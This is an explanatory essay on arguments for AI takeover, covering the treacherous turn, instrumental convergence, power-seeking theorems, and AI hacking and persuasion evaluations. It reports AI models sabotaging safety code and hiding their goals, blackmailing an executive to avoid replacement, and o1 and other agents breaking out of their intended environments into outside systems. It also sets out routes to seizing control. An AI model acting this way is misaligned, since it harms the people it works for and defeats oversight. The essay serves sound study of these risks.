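Bostrom called the worst case of this the treacherous turn. While an AI is weak, it behaves well because its makers would otherwise change it or shut it down, and it keeps behaving well as it becomes more capable. Once nobody can stop it, good behaviour no longer serves any purpose, and it acts on the goals it has had all along. The treacherous turn is the transition from covert preparation to open action in the sequence that *Superintelligence 8* summarises.

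Ordinary engineering experience could lead people to trust advanced AI too much. Bostrom imagines years in which smarter self-driving cars have fewer accidents and smarter robots do less damage, until everybody has concluded that smarter means safer. But a system that hides harmful goals until it can act on them would pass the same tests as a safe one, so passing them is only weak evidence of safety.

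To make a turn of this kind, an AI must have a goal that reaches beyond its present task, understand that people are testing it, and hide its intentions without a slip. An AI that met only the first two conditions would reveal its intentions, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*. Researchers therefore have some reason to look for clumsy early attempts, and two experiments from 2025 found behaviour of roughly that type.

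In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), a team mostly from Anthropic, studied what happens when a coding model learns to cheat. They took a model trained only to predict text and gave it extra documents describing ways to pass automatic tests without solving the problem, such as making a program stop early with a signal that the test software treats as success. They then trained the model on programming tasks used in Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

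The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests for other kinds of bad behaviour that it had not been trained to show. When the team set it to work on the code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. When they asked about its goals, in about half the cases it planned in its private reasoning to give a harmless answer and conceal the real one. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

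The most interesting result was that other misbehaviour fell by 75–90% when the instructions during training told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, although it still cheated as much as ever, in more than 99% of cases. Whether learning to cheat made the model misbehave in other ways therefore depended on how cheating was presented, which one sentence could change. Belrose and Pope could take this as a sign that developers can steer training the way they want, but their opponents could answer that the developers had to discover the problem first. The set-up was also artificial, since the team supplied the ways to cheat and chose tasks where they would work. In addition, a model that reasons openly about deceiving people is easier to catch than one that does not.

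*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 finished models from several companies by giving them control of email accounts at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that the firm will replace it that afternoon and that the executive behind the decision is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The behaviour almost disappeared when there was neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict between the firm's plans and the model's assigned goal.

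In another version, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. A treacherous turn would require this pattern. But the pattern could also have arisen because a model that gets carried along by a dramatic story might be more likely both to call it real and to play the blackmailer.

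The scenario gave the model few other options and put the compromising information where it was sure to find it. When the researchers published, they knew of no such case in actual use. Both experiments show that models trained by ordinary methods can deceive people and work against them, but neither shows a model carrying a goal of its own from one task to another. The real break-ins by AI agents in 2026 don't clearly show this either, since they happened during assigned tests.

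### The AI's own alignment problem

If developers cannot be sure of giving an AI the goals they want, an AI that builds a successor has the same problem. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) used this to argue against the first part of the classic takeover story, which assumes that a capable system with almost any goal would improve itself because a smarter system is better at reaching the goal. Yudkowsky and Soares still write, in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, that AIs able to improve themselves "probably will".

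Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that the improved system might not share the original's goal. Suppose an AI wants to prove theorems and builds a more capable successor that turns out to prefer something else. This would be a disaster for the first AI, because the successor would protect its own goal and be better at getting its way. The first AI might hope to stop just before its goals begin to drift, but Salib doubts that it could predict the change unless it had solved interpretability, the problem of reading a network's goals from its weights. On Lawfare's podcast, he said that if AIs can recognise the danger of self-improvement before they are able to improve themselves, the risk is lower than the standard story suggests.

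This argument uses the pessimists' own premises, since anyone who thinks alignment is extremely hard should expect it to be hard for an AI too, at least for a while. But a system that is better than people at AI research may also be better at alignment research, and its problem is easier if its goal is simple. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. An AI can also improve in some ways with little risk of changing its goals. For example, it can become more powerful by running more copies of itself on more chips, without changing its weights.

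An AI may also have no preference about its successor's goals. Salib's argument applies to a system with long-term goals that it tries to protect. A model that aims only to finish its current task has no reason to hold back when that task is to train a better model. If several AIs were free to improve themselves, the careful ones would hold back, so the next generation would come from the careless ones.

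An AI that was reluctant to build a successor could still be dangerous, because it might first seek power at its existing level of ability and build the successor only once it had learned how to do so safely. Its reluctance would then delay the intelligence explosion without preventing the takeover. The long middle part of the Sable story is close to this.

For now, people at Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than the AI, decide to train the next model and set their current models to work on it. A model that objected would have to refuse or do the work badly on purpose. Its developers would notice a refusal and probably train it away. Doing the work badly would be sabotage of the kind MacDiarmid's team measured, and if it succeeded, the developers might see only a disappointing training run.

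## Why most goals would call for the world's resources

An unintended goal may sound harmless, such as calculating as many digits of π as possible. An AI with only this goal would not wish anyone harm, but the sixth assumption in the takeover argument is that it would still come into conflict with people, because the calculation could always use more of the energy and matter they live on.

### Common means to different ends

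In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2008) argued that giving an AI a harmless goal does not make it harmless. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will appear in any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system unless its designers counteract them. He expected such systems to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Bostrom developed the idea in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*, and in chapter 7 of *Superintelligence*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. He listed five, and the AI that calculates π has a reason for each:

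- It should stay in operation, because it calculates nothing after a shutdown.
- It should keep its present goal, because a version of itself with a different goal would stop calculating.
- It should become more intelligent, so that it finds faster methods.
- It should develop better technology, such as more efficient computers.
- It should acquire resources, because more matter and energy mean more computers.

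LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions some exceptions, such as an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible or to be as unintelligent as possible. Bostrom claimed only that the five means would help with a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations. Together with the orthogonality thesis, this lets him draw some conclusions about an AI whose goal nobody can guess. People could be in its way because they might try to stop it and because they are made of matter that it could use.

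### A majority of possible rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this argument into a theorem. It shows that a tendency to keep options open can come from the structure of a situation, without any humanlike drive. The result is a reply to some critics who had suggested that people who worry about power-seeking AI are projecting human ambition onto machines.

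Suppose an agent can either let people shut it down, which leads to end state A, or stay on and then choose between end states B, C and D. It remains forever in the state it reaches and collects that state's reward at every step. We don't know its goal, so we assign four different rewards, say 10, 5, 2 and 1, to the four states in each of the 24 possible orders.

| State with the highest reward | Number of orders | Best first move |
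|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | Allow the shutdown |
| B | 6 | Stay on |
| C | 6 | Stay on |
| D | 6 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in 18 of the 24 orders. Any four different rewards would give the same count. If the agent could reach 99 end states by staying on, that would be the best choice in 99% of the orders.

In the proof, swapping the rewards of A and B whenever A has the highest reward produces an order in which staying on is best. Every order that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that favours staying on, so shutdown can never have a majority. Turner and colleagues prove this for much more complicated environments, as long as the larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller one after some relabelling. In general, they prove only that at least as many orders favour the larger set as the smaller one, which is weaker than the three-to-one majority in the example.

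They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do on average across many possible rewards. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in state A can expect 0.5 per step. An agent that can choose the best of B, C and D can expect 0.75, so staying on gives it more power.

One of their examples is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. They keep the rules of movement but replace the scoring system with arbitrary rewards. Most of these rewards are unrelated to eating dots, but for most of them the best strategy still avoids an immediate death, because a living player can reach thousands of other outcomes.

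The result about end states applies only to an agent that acts optimally in a world with a finite number of states and cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. In one of the group's examples, an agent that looks only one step ahead is no more likely to take the branch with more options. The goals of present-day models may not extend beyond the current task, in which case the result would not apply to them.

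More power isn't always best, even for a far-sighted agent. In another of their examples, one route keeps three end states open and a second keeps only two of those three. The first route gives more power, but the second is best for two thirds of randomly drawn rewards because it reaches the two shared states sooner.

Turner and colleagues say that their mathematics does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power, because trained systems rarely act optimally and real agents usually see only part of their surroundings. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The takeover argument depends more on this conjecture than on the theorem, since an AI could avoid being shut down without taking anything from anyone.

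### What the count leaves out

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires would be drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what it would probably do. He calls the AI Sia and assumes that she is no more likely to want one possible future than another, and that how much she wants one future is independent of how much she wants any other.

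If Sia faces a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to suit her desires better. This is true even if one action is to seize a continent and the other is to do nothing, because her desires are drawn at random and she is as likely to dislike owning a continent as to like it.

With three or more actions, a bias appears towards those that leave less to chance. A gamble over many outcomes averages good and bad ones, so it is rarely the best or the worst option. For a simple version of Gallow's model, the spread of possible values for an action is proportional to

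√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

where the p's are the probabilities of its possible outcomes. A certain outcome scores 1, a coin toss between two outcomes about 0.71, and an even chance of four outcomes 0.5. A wider spread makes an action more likely to come first. The effect can be modest. In an example with three actions, Sia chooses the most predictable one about 38% of the time and the other two about 33% and 29%.

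Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom expected, and another towards actions that allow more choices later, as in the small tree above. He finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources. Becoming more intelligent could even leave more to chance, since Sia can't predict what a cleverer version of herself would choose. He concludes that the biases he does find support Bostrom's expectation of catastrophe weakly at best.

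Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that resources would help Sia if she had them, and that getting them would be worth the trouble. The first may be true, but it does not imply the second. He notes that being a billionaire might help him, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values his time more. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build an empire would delay the delivery.

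A defender could answer that obtaining resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so we cannot know what the drawbacks would be for Sia without knowing her desires. That is correct if her desires are completely random, but this assumption makes his model a poor guide to the AI that Bostrom and Yudkowsky fear. They worry about a system that training has made good at achieving ambitious results in the world. Such a system would probably choose between calculating and building computers mainly by which gave the better result.

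In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad (2024) points out that many agents seek some power, but the takeover argument requires them to seek so much that humanity permanently loses control of its future. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI with several goals could have similar reasons to limit the power it seeks.

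Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects that power-seeking theorems leave out designers almost entirely. Turner and colleagues count every ordering of the rewards equally, but developers try to choose good ones. Thorstad compares this with counting his own possible attitudes to an old lady at a street crossing. He could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most orderings of these four options would put a crime first, but it is hardly luck that he prefers to help. Belrose and Pope's objection to the counting argument about scheming applies here too.

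The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep for ever. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most rewards favour going there, so developers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour. Similarly, if we split shutdown in the small tree into four states that differ only in the colour of the power light, shutdown has four of the seven end states, and most orders favour it.

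Thorstad's case for optimism is less convincing. In an example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it said no, giving sensible moral reasons. But this shows only that the model can identify what people consider wrong. The models that blackmailed an executive in the experiments by Lynch and colleagues could presumably also have explained why blackmail is wrong.

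These criticisms remove the mathematical support for the idea that an arbitrary AI would probably try to take over. A more limited claim survives, which doesn't assume that goals are drawn at random. If an AI wants something that will take many years, and people would stop it if they could, then it has a reason to prevent a shutdown, which would keep it from achieving most of what it could. How far it would go depends on what else it cares about and how likely it is to succeed. For the takeover argument, a single AI willing to go that far would be enough if it had a decisive lead, even if most AIs would not.

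### Some resources or nearly all of them

An AI with a reason to acquire resources might stop at a few data centres. Whether it would seek more depends mainly on how the value of its results grows with the resources it uses.

The clearest danger is a goal with no upper limit, where twice as much of something is twice as good. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and could make a million times as many by taking over the world. Even if a failed attempt meant making none, trying would be worthwhile with any chance of success above one in a million. Few people value anything this way, since a second fortune usually matters less to them than the first. An AI that valued each extra paperclip less than the last would still prefer more, but would accept less risk to get them.

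Limiting the goal does not entirely solve the problem. Bostrom imagines an AI that must make exactly one million paperclips. After counting them, it can never be completely sure its count is right. More sensors and computers would let it check again and become slightly more certain. If its only goal is to maximize the probability of success, it never has a reason to stop checking, and it could use up as many resources as an AI with an unlimited goal.

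However, an AI with a limited goal has much less to gain from a takeover. If an AI built to make a million paperclips is already 99.9% sure that it has made them, even a perfect takeover could raise that probability by only 0.1 percentage points. Attempting one would be irrational if it carried more than about a 0.1% chance of ruining everything the AI had achieved. Such an AI would attack only if it was almost certain to win, while an AI with an unlimited goal might gamble early.

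Designers could instead ask for a result that is good enough, such as a 95% chance of making a million paperclips. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky doubts that this restraint would last. A plan that uses the whole planet also gives at least a 95% chance, so the instruction doesn't rule it out. And if an agent designed to limit its own effort could build another agent without that limit, doing so might be the easiest way to reach its goal.

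Yudkowsky's simpler argument is that competition favors persistent AIs. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He argues that easygoing AIs make less money, so developers keep training for persistence. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. Instead of giving up, o1 scanned the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the secret it was looking for.

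The incident is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, and that persistence can take a model outside the situation its designers planned. It is weaker evidence that a model would seek unlimited resources. The model took the access it needed to get the secret, which was all the task required. The takeover argument depends on a system that would have kept acquiring computers afterwards.

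#### What there is to take

Bostrom estimated in *Superintelligence* how much an AI could eventually use if its goal had no limit. Probes travelling at half the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range, and probes at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 2 × 10²⁰. If a tenth of those stars had a planet that could support a billion people for a billion years, there would be room for around 10³⁵ human lives. Bostrom calculated that computers powered by the stars could run at least 10⁵⁸ simulated human lives.

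The figures depend on technology that nobody has built, but his point would hold even if they were a thousand times too high or too low. An AI that valued results without limit could achieve far more elsewhere than on Earth, so it would have a very strong reason to make sure nobody stopped it from leaving.

The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. *On Eating the Sun* explains that the maximum number of calculations a computer can perform per second is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. On this view, a sufficiently advanced AI might want to take the Sun apart for its mass as well as collect its light.

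### Whether people would keep a share

Some people who favour rapid AI development argue that superintelligences would leave humanity alone because the solar system is so big that they could find plenty of resources elsewhere and would have little reason to bother with Earth.

Yudkowsky answers by comparing an AI that could spare Earth's sunlight to a billionaire who could give away a small sum. An AI that wanted all of the Sun's energy could surround it with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that Earth still had daylight would mean giving up about 0.000000045% of the Sun's output, less than half a billionth. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give $77 to anyone who asks, but he doesn't, because being able to afford it isn't a reason to do it. Even if he gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before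 making three billion gifts, and there are far more possible things than that to spend $77 on.

The comparison refutes the argument it is aimed at, because an indifferent AI has no reason to give up sunlight just because the amount is small. But this holds only if the AI is completely indifferent to people, and Paul Christiano has argued in online discussions that it might not be. Many humans would give up something to preserve a species they have no use for, and an AI trained on human writing could end up with a trace of the same concern. Even a trace might be enough, since an AI that valued human survival at only a billionth of everything else it could do with sunlight would still prefer to leave the gap. If it also had 10²⁰ other stars to use, it would need even less concern.

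Yudkowsky replies that an AI which cared about people even slightly would already be partly aligned, and he does not think developers know how to achieve that. He adds that such an AI wouldn't need a large solar system to keep people alive. The bodies of eight billion people run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The two men therefore disagree mostly about what training produces, which brings the argument back to the fifth assumption.

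Sparing people may also require an AI to give up more than the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that took the Sun apart for its matter would have to provide Earth with another source of light and heat. Earth's mass is about three millionths of the Sun's, a share thousands of times larger than the share of the Sun's light that falls on Earth, and the AI would have to leave that mass unused. People left free could build a rival AI, and an AI in a hurry would find Earth's materials easier to reach than those elsewhere. An AI that cared only slightly about people might not accept all these losses and risks. It might also act on its concern in a way that people would hate, such as keeping a few of them in something like a zoo.

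#### Trade

People might instead earn their share by working. One reason to think they could is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
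|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania, but its advantage is bigger in buns. If it makes 30 extra buns and exchanges them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries save time. By the same reasoning, superintelligent AIs could gain by trading with people who are worse than them at everything.

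The principle doesn't determine how much people would earn. A human body needs about 100 watts of food energy, and growing the food takes far more sunlight than that. If an AI could do a person's job with one watt, no employer would pay the person more than the price of one watt. Both sides might still gain from the exchange, but the wage wouldn't buy enough food to keep the person alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

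Comparative advantage also assumes that each side keeps what it has. Freedonia saves one hour in 26 by trading with Sylvania, but it might gain much more by taking Sylvania's land. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European settlement of the Americas, where the land was often worth more to the settlers than anything its inhabitants could sell them.

#### Property and law

People who could not earn a living could still live on what they own, if the AIs respected their property. Robin Hanson argues in *Prefer Law To Values* that they would. He thinks it matters more for AIs to share a legal system with us than to share our values. A society of many AIs would need property and contract law to settle its own disputes. Hanson argues that workers today do not kill retired people who produce nothing and take their savings partly because doing so would threaten the laws that protect everybody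 else.

His argument assumes many AIs of similar strength. A single AI with a decisive lead would have no equals to make agreements with, and so no need for courts. Even a society of many AIs could keep strict property rights for its members and deny them to humans. European settlers had elaborate property law among themselves while they took land from people outside it. The comparison with retired people may also fail, because workers expect to grow old and have parents they care about, whereas an AI will never become human.

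Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose bringing AIs into the legal system before they are strong enough to ignore it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they describe the present relationship between people and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. An AI with goals of its own can expect people to shut it down or retrain it if they discover those goals, and people can expect it to resist. Neither can make a binding promise, because an AI cannot own anything or sue anyone. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring claims for harm. The two sides could then make small trades, and each would lose its future gains from trade if it attacked.

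Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that trade with people brings an AI one unit of value a year, and that it values each year's gains 5% less than the previous year's. All its future trade is then worth 20 units, so it should keep the peace unless it expects to gain more than that by attacking, after allowing for the damage and the chance of defeat. If AIs later learn to do everything that people do for a hundredth of the price, all its future trade might be worth only a fifth of a unit, while the land and power plants it could seize would keep their value.

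Rights would therefore deter an attack best while AIs still needed human work and had reason to fear human resistance. They might also divide the AIs, because one that owned property under human law could lose it if another AI overthrew that law, and so would have a reason to warn people about the attempt. But the owners of valuable AI systems would have to let those systems keep some of their earnings, and people would have to honour contracts with machines they could still switch off.

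## How intelligence could turn into control of the world

The seventh assumption in the takeover argument is that an AI that wanted the world's resources could take them from the people, companies and armies that hold them now. A superintelligence in a data centre would start with no hands, no money and no legal rights, and its owners could cut its power. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that enough intelligence could overcome all these handicaps.

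### Six superpowers

Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. The uses in this table come from *Superintelligence 8*, and the last column gives examples of how each superpower could help with the others.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | How it could feed the others |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent | It could build any skill it lacked |
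| Strategy | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | It could choose when to use each of the other skills, and when to hide them |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control and winning support | Researchers, investors and officials could work for it |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping | Stolen computers could run more copies of it |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Inventions could earn money or give it better chips |
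| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on taking over | Money could buy compute, laboratories and staff |

An AI might not need all six abilities at the start. One that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that an AI extremely good at manipulation could instead get human researchers to improve it, and so could one with ordinary social skills and a lot of money from business or hacking.

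Some of these exchanges would be slow or risky. Hiring a research team takes time, even with money, and the owner of a stolen computer may notice the theft. The six skills could therefore strengthen one another without leading to explosive growth.

Bostrom also defined the superpowers relative to other agents. An AI that can break into any network built in 2020 doesn't have the hacking superpower in 2027 if the defenders have AI that is just as good. This makes it hard to tell whether a model has a superpower by testing that model alone. But researchers have measured two of the six skills, hacking and persuasion, well enough to show how much models have improved.

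### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models, partly by having them attack simulated company networks. In one simulation, The Last Ones, an attacker must complete 32 steps to gain full control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first to finish. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that, in results AISI published a month later, Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

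AISI then spent five months on a much harder network called Zero Energy, which had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December AISI announced that two had. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs, not counting those cut short by an unrelated fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so a thousand such runs would cost less than $200,000.

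The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, neither people nor AI responded to the attack, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had no real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's design, cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that they also don't show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

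A test on real systems gave more mixed results. The security firm Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI, and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but GPT-6 Astra still failed more than 60% of the challenges.

All these tests end when the model reaches its target, but an AI taking over the world would also have to keep what it had taken. Suppose its plan required 20 operations, each with an independent 95% chance of going unnoticed. All 20 would stay secret only 36% of the time, or 82% if each had a 99% chance. A thief can succeed by getting into one badly protected network, but a covert takeover could fail because of a single mistake, so it would require far more reliability than any of these tests has measured.

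Defenders will also have better AI. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to reach Astra's level during 2027, because they trail the best models by four to six months. These models will also help attackers, but an AI that tried to seize computers in 2028 would face networks that other capable models had already searched for weaknesses. Many of those networks may remain vulnerable until someone installs the patches.

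#### Break-ins outside the laboratory

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic entered outside systems without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test in July. A few weeks later, Anthropic announced that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). AISI has also reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents in one of its own exercises, which covered seven models and 122 runs.

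These incidents show that agents will sometimes cross boundaries without authorisation, and that they are skilled enough to break into real companies' systems. They also show that developers can be slow to notice. The Hugging Face break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*. The newspaper quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

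They don't show that the agents were trying to gain lasting power. OpenAI called their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the evaluation. As far as anyone has reported, the agents did not try to keep control of the systems once the companies responded, and they controlled nothing in the physical world. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

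The incidents have also made people quicker to suspect AI. International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes speculation in November that superintelligence had caused disruptions at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority. Investigations instead pointed to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

### What a conversation can achieve

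An AI could persuade people to help it, without having to break into any systems. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The effects in the table are relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

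| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, who could earn bonuses and prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but did not significantly improve their results.

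AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, whereas the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true, and participants could hardly tell when their partner's claims were false.

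The finding about speed suggests that people guarding a dangerous AI could take the simple precaution of making it write briefly and slowly. But the models in the study were far from superintelligent, and even with this handicap they matched some of the best debaters in the world.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers about 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 and detected no difference in how much the groups gave. AI's effect on political attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

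The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The experiments are only weak evidence against this prediction, because giving a few pence costs people almost nothing. Persuading an engineer to help an AI escape would be much harder.

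An AI could talk to enormous numbers of people and might need only a few of them to help it. If one person in 10,000 would agree to do something seriously harmful, an AI that approached a million people would find about 100 helpers. The other 999,900 would have refused and could report the AI. To recruit accomplices safely, it would have to recognise the right people in advance or disguise what it was asking for.

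### Replacing human hands

An AI that had escaped its makers' control would still depend on people to make chips in a few extremely complicated factories, run power stations, repair cables and replace broken machines. If it got rid of people before it had another way to keep itself running, it would soon stop working.

#### Molecular machines

The molecular machines in Yudkowsky's 2008 story would free an AI from relying on people within about a week. They resemble the assemblers Drexler had proposed, which would hold reactive molecules in exactly the right place and join them. Assemblers that could copy themselves could multiply very quickly. Similarly, living cells build proteins from genetic instructions, and some bacteria can copy themselves in about 20 minutes.

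The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that assemblers could not work as Drexler described, because the "fingers" needed to control every atom in a reaction would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that assemblers don't need such fingers, since enzymes and the protein-building machinery of cells work without them. His reply convincingly answers the claim that molecular manufacturing is impossible in general. It doesn't show that a machine could build almost any structure, or that anyone could design one without years of failed attempts, and nobody has yet built a general assembler.

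Recent progress in biology supports part of Yudkowsky's story, in which the first technical step is to work out how proteins fold. From 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict many proteins' shapes in minutes, whereas laboratory measurement had often taken months. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that scientists had already measured. Scientists have no such collection for machinery that has never existed. A superintelligence might need fewer experiments than human scientists, but Yudkowsky assumes in his one-week schedule that it would need almost none.

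#### People who work for it

An AI could also pay or persuade people to act for it. Many workers, such as delivery drivers, already take instructions from software and might not know or care who controls it.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) see AI-directed human labour as the first stage of a much larger change. An AI could tell workers what to do at each step, so that people with little training could do skilled work. They estimate that this might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. The estimate depends on how much workers' productivity varies, and David Manheim objected that it assumes a normal distribution. He argued that good direction could raise output much further if the best workers are many times better than the average.

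This route uses factories and workers that already exist, so it could start sooner than the others. But it leaves the AI dependent on people, who can go on strike, change their minds or talk to the police.

#### Robots that build robots

Robots would remove an AI's dependence on people if they could mine materials, run power stations, and build chips and more robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. It adds that present systems are not close to that level.

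Davidson and Hadshar use the term "industrial explosion" for the growth that could follow an intelligence explosion. In its second stage, robot factories build more robot factories without human labour. They estimate that with today's physical technology and AI that can do all the thinking, the whole system could copy itself about once a year. They think the copying time might fall to weeks or days in the third stage, which resembles Drexler's molecular manufacturing.

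*The Industrial Explosion* expects doubling times to fall because manufacturers get better with experience. Under Wright's law, a pattern seen in many industries, the cost of a product drops by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. For the fastest stage, the paper uses living things as a comparison, since they already copy themselves from common materials. A commenter asks why biology should set an upper limit on speed, since nobody would take a cheetah's speed as the limit for a vehicle. But a fruit fly doesn't have to produce computer chips, and a machine that copies itself quickly might be useless for most other work.

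In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill say that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Copying a factory requires no new ideas, so a robot economy could grow exponentially even if research had stalled, though it would still need land, energy and minerals.

### How long seventeen doublings take

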